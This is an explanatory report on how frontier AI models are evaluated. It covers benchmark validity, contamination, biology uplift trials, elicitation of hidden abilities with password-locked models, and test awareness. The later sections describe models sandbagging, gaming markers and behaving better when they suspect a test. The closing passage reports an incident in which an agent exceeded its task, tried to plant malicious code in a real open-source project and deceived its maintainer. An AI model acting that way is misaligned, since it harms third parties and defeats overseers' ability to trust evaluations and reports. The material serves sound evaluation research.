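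Another way to check validity is to compare scores across tests. Two tests of the same capability should rank models similarly, and tests of different capabilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, after setting aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched one another. A high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

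Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may instead drive most scores. Reasoning and knowledge could then be distinct capabilities that improve together as developers build better models, much as children's height and vocabulary grow together. Correlations between rankings can't show which explanation is right.

How a test was scored also affected the rankings. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, in a statistical model that included both. The effect was clearest for tests in which another language model graded free-form answers.

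When a developer reports a high score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, as evidence of fairness, the score may mainly show that its model reasons well. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests.

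### Why two tests of "reasoning" can disagree

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present ADeLe, a method that rates what each question requires of a model on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to a top level that covers 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work is rated separately because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, even though it requires no more mathematical ability.

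GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions, from 20 benchmarks, because people would have taken a very long time to do it. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

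Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks were not specific, because their questions also required abilities the designers did not mean to test. Many were not sensitive either, because they lacked questions at some levels of the ability being tested. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the same model could score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one. Researchers who disagreed about whether models can reason had often given them tests of very different difficulty.

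An average score depends on the mixture of easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues instead define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, provided that the question's demands on other scales are no higher. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

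This is close to the difficulty-based definition of capability that Voudouris and colleagues proposed, and it shows that evaluators can measure difficulty for at least some tasks. The journal *Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft reports that the method predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy, better than traditional methods. (How impressive that is depends on the model's success rate. If a model gets 80% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.)

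The first version of ADeLe covers only text questions, and its scales don't yet capture what an agent needs to recover from its own mistakes partway through a 32-step attack. Evaluators would need to extend the scales considerably to assess dangerous capabilities.

### Answers the model has already seen

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Suppose the model with 40 successes had memorised the solutions to 30 of the 50 tasks and solved ten of the other 20. Its success rate on new tasks would be about 50%, well below the interval of 67% to 89%. A larger test from the same published source would narrow the interval but would still overestimate the model's success rate on new tasks.

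Exposure to benchmark data during training has probably raised models' scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues point to research in which models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that GPT-4's training included data from GSM8K and MATH, another mathematics benchmark, as Prandi, Suriani and colleagues note in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025).

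Contamination can happen without bad faith, because developers collect training data from the web, where people post and discuss test questions. It can also happen without any copying, if developers keep the training methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark and drop the others. Their models then gradually become specialised in that benchmark.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private, generating new ones with code, and checking whether models have already seen the material. Test designers can also put a unique sequence of characters, called a "canary string", in their files to help developers remove the test from their training data.

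### How few public questions concern dangerous capabilities

A valid, uncontaminated test is still of little use to a regulator if it measures the wrong capability. Prandi and colleagues counted how many questions in six public benchmarks bear on the capabilities and propensities that the EU Code tells developers to consider. Their list has nine propensities and 13 capabilities, one fewer than the Code's appendix. More than half of the 194,955 questions come from MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

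A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. The researchers had compared three models with human experts on a sample of 597 questions and chosen the one that agreed with the experts best. These are some of its counts:

| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
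| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Most of the relevant questions concerned propensities. On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about a tendency to make things up and 31% were about unreliable performance, though a question could count towards more than one category. These numbers make the benchmarks look more relevant than they are, because Gemini often counted an ordinary factual question as a test of whether a model makes things up.

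The smallest counts are uncertain because the sample of 597 probably contained few or no questions on the rarest subjects. The comparison with experts therefore doesn't help much in judging how well Gemini identified those questions. But the count of cyber questions could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be tiny.

The study's main limit is its choice of benchmarks. The researchers excluded coding tests, although coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks. They also excluded SecureBio's biology tests, which they list among those used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations from outside organisations, but the count includes none of these. It also omits agent tests such as AISI's simulated networks, which would add very few "questions" even if included.

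The zeros in the table mean that a developer could get excellent scores on all six benchmarks without producing any evidence about self-replication or evasion of oversight. Anyone outside the company who wants such evidence has to rely on other tests, which they usually can't inspect.

### Trials with people

Even a sound rule-in claim about a model does not establish that the model would lead to harm, because in most misuse scenarios a person has to get the right help from the model and act on it. Uplift trials measure this step. Early public trials, including two from 2024 by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, mostly dealt with planning on paper and finding information. In 2025, Anthropic reported notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Many of these early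 studies had only around ten participants.

Two larger studies of biology appeared in February 2026, and their findings suggest different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on computer-based problems from eight benchmarks. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some could use several leading models, and others had only the internet.

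The study was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds to work with or without models, usually on a single coding task. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, switched between the two conditions from one task to the next.

Across all the tasks, the models multiplied novices' accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with practical laboratory problems, novices with models scored 28%, novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts with only the internet scored 22%.

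Participants showed no benefit from using models on one task, a long virology design problem. The group with models scored 53% and the group without them scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed the part of the task where a model would have helped most.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight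 weeks on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
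| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main outcome, and chance would often produce a difference that small. Of the other rows, only the last is statistically significant on its own. People with models also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

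After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that access to AI made success less likely.

Neither study measured uplift in cybersecurity, and the laboratory result may not apply there. An agent that breaks into a practice network works entirely in software, so the attack doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill. For cyberattacks, how well a score predicts real harm depends more on how closely the test resembles a defended network.

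### Why a high score and a small uplift can both be true

The two trials used many of the same models. The best model available in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet models of that generation made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory work.

A model that scored 90% by itself would provide little uplift if people with a search engine could already score 85%. But people with only the internet got about 5% of the on-screen problems right.

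Much of the loss occurred in the interaction between the model and its user. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. A novice may not know what to ask or which answer to distrust. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

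Lack of physical skill was another obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a laboratory technique by watching someone than by reading a description. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 60% to 95%, but only one novice in ten has the manual skill to carry it out. Overall success would rise from 6% to 9.5%. A test of planning would show a gain of 35 percentage points, while the uplift on the whole task would be 3.5 points. A trial would need roughly 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that uplift.

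### Skilled users and later models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a detected effect is therefore weak evidence that the model had no effect.

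The participants were also not the users biosecurity experts worry about most. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a photograph of their work. Someone with a biology degree could ask better questions and catch more of the model's mistakes. Experts might gain less than novices on routine steps, because they need less help, but more on difficult ones. Neither trial gave models to experts, so neither can show which effect is larger.

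The models have changed too. Hong and colleagues mention newer tools, trained on genetic data and laboratory protocols, that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the main tasks where the general models gave novices poor help. Anyone basing a safety argument on a small uplift measured in mid-2025 would have to explain why the result still holds for a model released in late 2026.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did each step as a separate exercise. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment, avoid detection and make the whole sequence work. The trial may therefore understate how much a model could help a skilled person and overstate how far a novice would get alone.

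Larger trials with more skilled participants would answer some of these objections, but they would take months. During the eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended.

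## What does a failed test show?

Suppose a model makes 60 attempts to break into a practice network and fails every time. Its developer would like to make a rule-out claim, which is that the model can't do it. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the evaluator can say only that the model succeeds less than about once in 20 attempts.

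A 4.9% success rate may be enough for an attacker, since 100 attempts would then produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Further testing lowers the limit slowly. It takes about 300 consecutive failures to reach 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once needs about 58 failures for each attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means more than 5,800 consecutive failures, whereas one genuine success can be enough to support a rule-in claim.

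The attempts are rarely independent, either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the 60 failures came from six attempts on each of ten networks, they are closer to ten observations than to 60 as evidence about other networks. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

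Even 5,800 failures would be evidence only about the set-up that produced them. If every attempt used the same prompt, the same tools and a budget of two million tokens, the statistical limit applies only to that combination. Nobody has measured the success rate of an attacker with a better network scanner or ten times the budget, and more attempts with the same set-up wouldn't reveal it. The evaluator has to search for better set-ups, a process called elicitation, and then argue that the search went at least as far as an attacker's would.

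### Larger budgets

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, estimated how much a finished model gains from techniques including prompting methods, tools, scaffolding and ways of choosing among several answers. It converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An evaluator who tested a model without these techniques could therefore badly underestimate what its users would soon be able to do with it.

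The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured how models perform when given more computation during a test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. The limit for a single run ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined attacker might get better performance from the same models.

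For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared success at the budget that evaluators usually allow with success at the larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
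| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which may be why more tokens added so little. HealthBench had a tiny budget, yet multiplying it by about 600 made almost no difference. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether a larger budget will raise scores on a new test.

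Plotting success against tokens spent is more informative than reporting a score at one budget. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the test has not found the limit of the model's capability. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million tokens. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, seemed to have levelled off because it was already completing a high proportion of the steps.

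A curve that stays flat near the bottom is much better evidence of inability than a single low score. However, a time limit, a cap on the number of turns, or poor handling of long transcripts can also flatten the curve when the model could have scored higher.

Newer models make the budget harder to choose. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who set the budget at the point where last year's model levelled off would therefore cut this year's model short, and would understate its capability more than the older model's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. A test at one small budget might show no difference between two models that would perform very differently for someone willing to pay for a larger one.

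Extra spending may also improve an agent's performance more on offensive tasks than on defensive ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran security agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and on BOTS v1, a set of defensive investigations. Success on the hacking challenges rose with spending, because longer runs let the agent try more commands and gave it more chances to recover from mistakes. On the defensive tasks, the most expensive runs did not necessarily do best. A low score on a cheap test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is poor at offence than that it is poor at defence, though two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general rule.

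### Further attempts, with and without feedback

In the AISI study, letting a model answer more than once improved results on all five non-cyber benchmarks. The average gain from the first answer to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where further answers added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

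How much feedback an evaluator should give the model during a test depends on the threat. Someone trying stolen passwords on a network finds out at once whether one works, so a test without feedback would underestimate what the model can do for them. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong, so a test with instant, perfect feedback would overestimate how much the model could help.

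Scoring also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The higher rates therefore overstate how much repeated attempts help a user who can't recognise the right answer.

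### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning can change a test result more than extra attempts do. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with downloadable weights, on synthetic records of agents working through security challenges. Its single-attempt success rate on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 2.0% to 7.7%, while a second attempt raised the original model's rate only to 3.0%. Given one attempt at each of 60 randomly chosen puzzles, a model with a 2.0% success rate would fail them all about 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a model with a 7.7% rate.

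One can object that the training taught the model new skills rather than bringing out existing ones. For Harding and Sharadin, whether the result is evidence about the original model would depend on how much training it took. This distinction hardly matters for a decision about releasing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same training.

To check whether fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't display, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough,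 and sometimes also unlocked other hidden abilities. Without good demonstrations, recovery was less reliable.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid models' abilities more thoroughly. Prompting alone still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked. Most dangerous tasks are more like programming than answering multiple-choice questions, so a failed test in which the evaluator tried only prompting is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability.

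### When a failure sets an upper limit

Many researchers treat every score as a lower limit on what a model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works out what would have to be true for a score to serve as an upper limit.

In one approach, the evaluator chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model plants in its developer's code each month. The evaluator then finds a similar task that is safe to run, gets the model to perform as well as possible on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the real harm. In this test, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and a specially prepared version of the model stands in for the model as it might behave in use. The limit holds if each stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

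For human attackers, this depends on the red team's labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try and are probably more skilled. The wider open-source community may find better ways to use the model after the test, but the contractors can read what it publishes, just as terrorists can, and repeat the test with the new methods. Retesting only helps if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a later test shows it is dangerous. The test also gives no assurance about a national intelligence service, which could easily have more staff and money than the red team.

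A model may do worse in a test than in use because it avoids harmful tasks, imitates what a person would write instead of working out the best approach, or deliberately underperforms. One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This training tends to remove habits that appear across many tasks, including a general reluctance to help with anything dangerous, but it may miss a habit that appears only on the few tasks that matter most.

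The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one and then test it on tasks held back from the training. Redwood Research argues that a failure after this treatment limits the risk if:

- a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks
- the training gives a worse score to underperformance
- the training removes the behaviour that it scores badly

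Each condition can fail. An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might use five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another model, and that task is in the test set, the training doesn't correct the holding back. The evaluator could make the two sets more alike, but the training might then teach the model the skill being tested, so a success would no longer show that the model had the skill before training.

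Scoring becomes unreliable when people can't recognise or demonstrate work as good as the model's best. This could happen even with a model that is worse than people overall, because its best methods may differ from theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to copy the experts could make it worse at the tasks, and the evaluator might mistake the drop in performance for a lack of ability. People do have the advantage of time, since an expert can spend a week judging or improving on something a model produced in five minutes.

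Training can fail even when the scoring is good. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. If the model underperforms on only a few of many training tasks, the effect on its average score may be too small for the training to correct. Training that rewards the model's own successful attempts can't reinforce its best strategy if the model never tries it.

Redwood Research concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question", and it regards stress tests like the one with password-locked models as the strongest evidence available. But these tests can only show that elicitation recovers an ability up to a level researchers have already seen, because somebody had to observe the ability before hiding it. They provide no direct evidence about abilities that nobody has yet brought out in any model.

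### Running out of hard tasks

To rule out a capability, evaluators need a test that the model fails, but by 2026 the best models were passing most of the available tests. METR's work on time horizons is the clearest record of this.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt them, and it averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form of that curve, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

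1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so it can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents usually finish several times faster.

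To elicit a model's abilities, METR first tries different scaffolding on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then has the model attempt each test task six times. Afterwards, its staff look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, but even that contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks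 both shorter and longer than that length. It had few longer tasks, and for many of those it had only an estimate of how long a person would take. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought that estimate was much too low. Experts who know a test well can misjudge how long it will remain difficult.

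METR responded by adding much longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's original chart had shown that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. With the new tasks included, some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

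If the horizon doubles every four months, 12 hours becomes 96 hours in a year. A professional would need more than two working weeks for one task of that length, and a reliable average time requires several people, some of whom will fail. Test designers would have to commission this work before knowing whether the next model could do the task easily.

METR's individual time horizons are also less precise than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could become as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28. A regulator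 could use such data to support the claim that models are improving quickly, but would be unwise to base a legal threshold on a particular number of hours.

Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people two minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to use the past trend to predict when a model will be able to carry out a month-long attack.

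Software cannot check the answers to some of METR's new tasks, and Newsroom America describes two of these on which the models did badly. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research, one of the capabilities the EU Code lists. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because elicitation is hardest on tasks that depend on human judgement. When experts have to read every answer, an evaluator can't practically run thousands of attempts or tell the model after each one whether it was right. There is also little reliable material for fine-tuning. The failures may well reflect a real lack of ability, but the methods that would best confirm this don't work well on this kind of task.

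### The value of a well-funded failure

Failed tests still have value, even though no evaluator can try every set-up. A regulator who insisted on trying them all could never accept that any model lacks a capability. A claim about particular attackers over a particular period is more useful, and a failed test can be good evidence for it if the evaluator made a serious effort.

If an evaluator tries 60 times and fails every time, the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds in a single attempt is below 5%, provided the attacker's set-up is no better than the evaluator's. The same result offers almost no reassurance about an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

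A plot of success against budget helps establish that last condition. Suppose evaluators spend up to 100 million tokens on each run, try several kinds of scaffolding and fine-tune the model on related tasks, but success stays close to zero. An amateur with a budget of one million tokens is well within the range they tested. McFadyen and colleagues note that the low end of the curve is informative about attackers with few resources and the high end about those with many. Testing far beyond an amateur's budget therefore gives some protection against mistakes in any single set-up.

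The most serious objection to this reasoning is that thousands of amateur attackers may search more widely than one professional team, and one of them may find a trick that the team missed. Redwood Research's comparison of labour partly answers this, since the red team can be larger than the likely group of attackers and can adopt any trick that becomes public. But an attacker may keep a trick secret, which is a reason to leave a safety margin. Song and colleagues point out in the Singapore Consensus that this margin could be smaller if measurement were more precise.

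The evidence also weakens over time, even though the model's weights stay the same. People publish better scaffolding and training methods, and computing gets cheaper, so an attacker can soon afford what only a government could pay for at the time of the test. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation and, if the result changes, add safeguards or withdraw the model. If METR's one to two weeks is typical, testing every few months is feasible.

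A developer that has released a model's weights can repeat the test but can't act on the result, so its rule-out claim has to hold against every method that anyone invents for as long as copies exist. A pre-release test that measured Qwen3-14B's 2.0% success rate would have been accurate for the model as it stood, but within months of the release *Cyber-Zero* presented a version that succeeded almost four times as often.

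## Can results be trusted when a model recognises or games the test?

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model tried, and a high score is evidence of a capability only if the model did the task it was given. Three problems can therefore make results misleading. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, by the model or by its developer's design. *Gaming* is getting a good score illegitimately, such as by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that marks the work.

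A model that recognises a test could sandbag (deliberately underperform), which makes its capability score too low, or exploit flaws in the marking, which makes it too high. Recognition alone doesn't change the score, because the model still has to solve the tasks. Sandbagging and cheating can also cancel out in the total. If a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, deliberately fails 20 of those and cheats to pass 20 that it can't solve, it would still score 60%, but the evaluator would be wrong about 40 tasks.

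A propensity result is more fragile, because recognising the test can distort it directly. A model that avoids misconduct whenever it suspects a test will look better behaved than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, and so look worse than it is. Sandbagging and gaming are themselves propensities, so catching a model doing either is evidence about how it behaves, though the measured rate of cheating will be too low if the model hides it.

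### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models the transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

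These measurements depend on the method. A question that brought out one model's ability to spot tests could be nearly useless with another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. They also found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. A study that mixes transcripts from several developers' models may therefore partly measure writing style.

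Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition during the test by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20% of the time early in its training and 80% by the end.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with downloadable weights, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. A probe's output for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The probes may have partly detected style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks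 and the others from chats. A similar probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) sometimes misclassified users' ordinary maths questions as tests.

### Whether recognition changes what models do

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then took misaligned actions more often,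 so the unaltered tests had made it look better behaved than it was.

Some newer models may be more sensitive to being told that a task is a test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task. Because the line told the model about the test, the experiment shows how Fable 5.2 acts on that information but not how often it would recognise a test unaided.

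Anthropic has looked for such effects inside its models, according to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). For the system card of Mythos 5.2 (the report published with the model), the company used tools that read internal activity during behavioural audits. A judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card doesn't report which way the choices went or how much they changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct the audit's results for awareness. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

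### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

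In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, but the model also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

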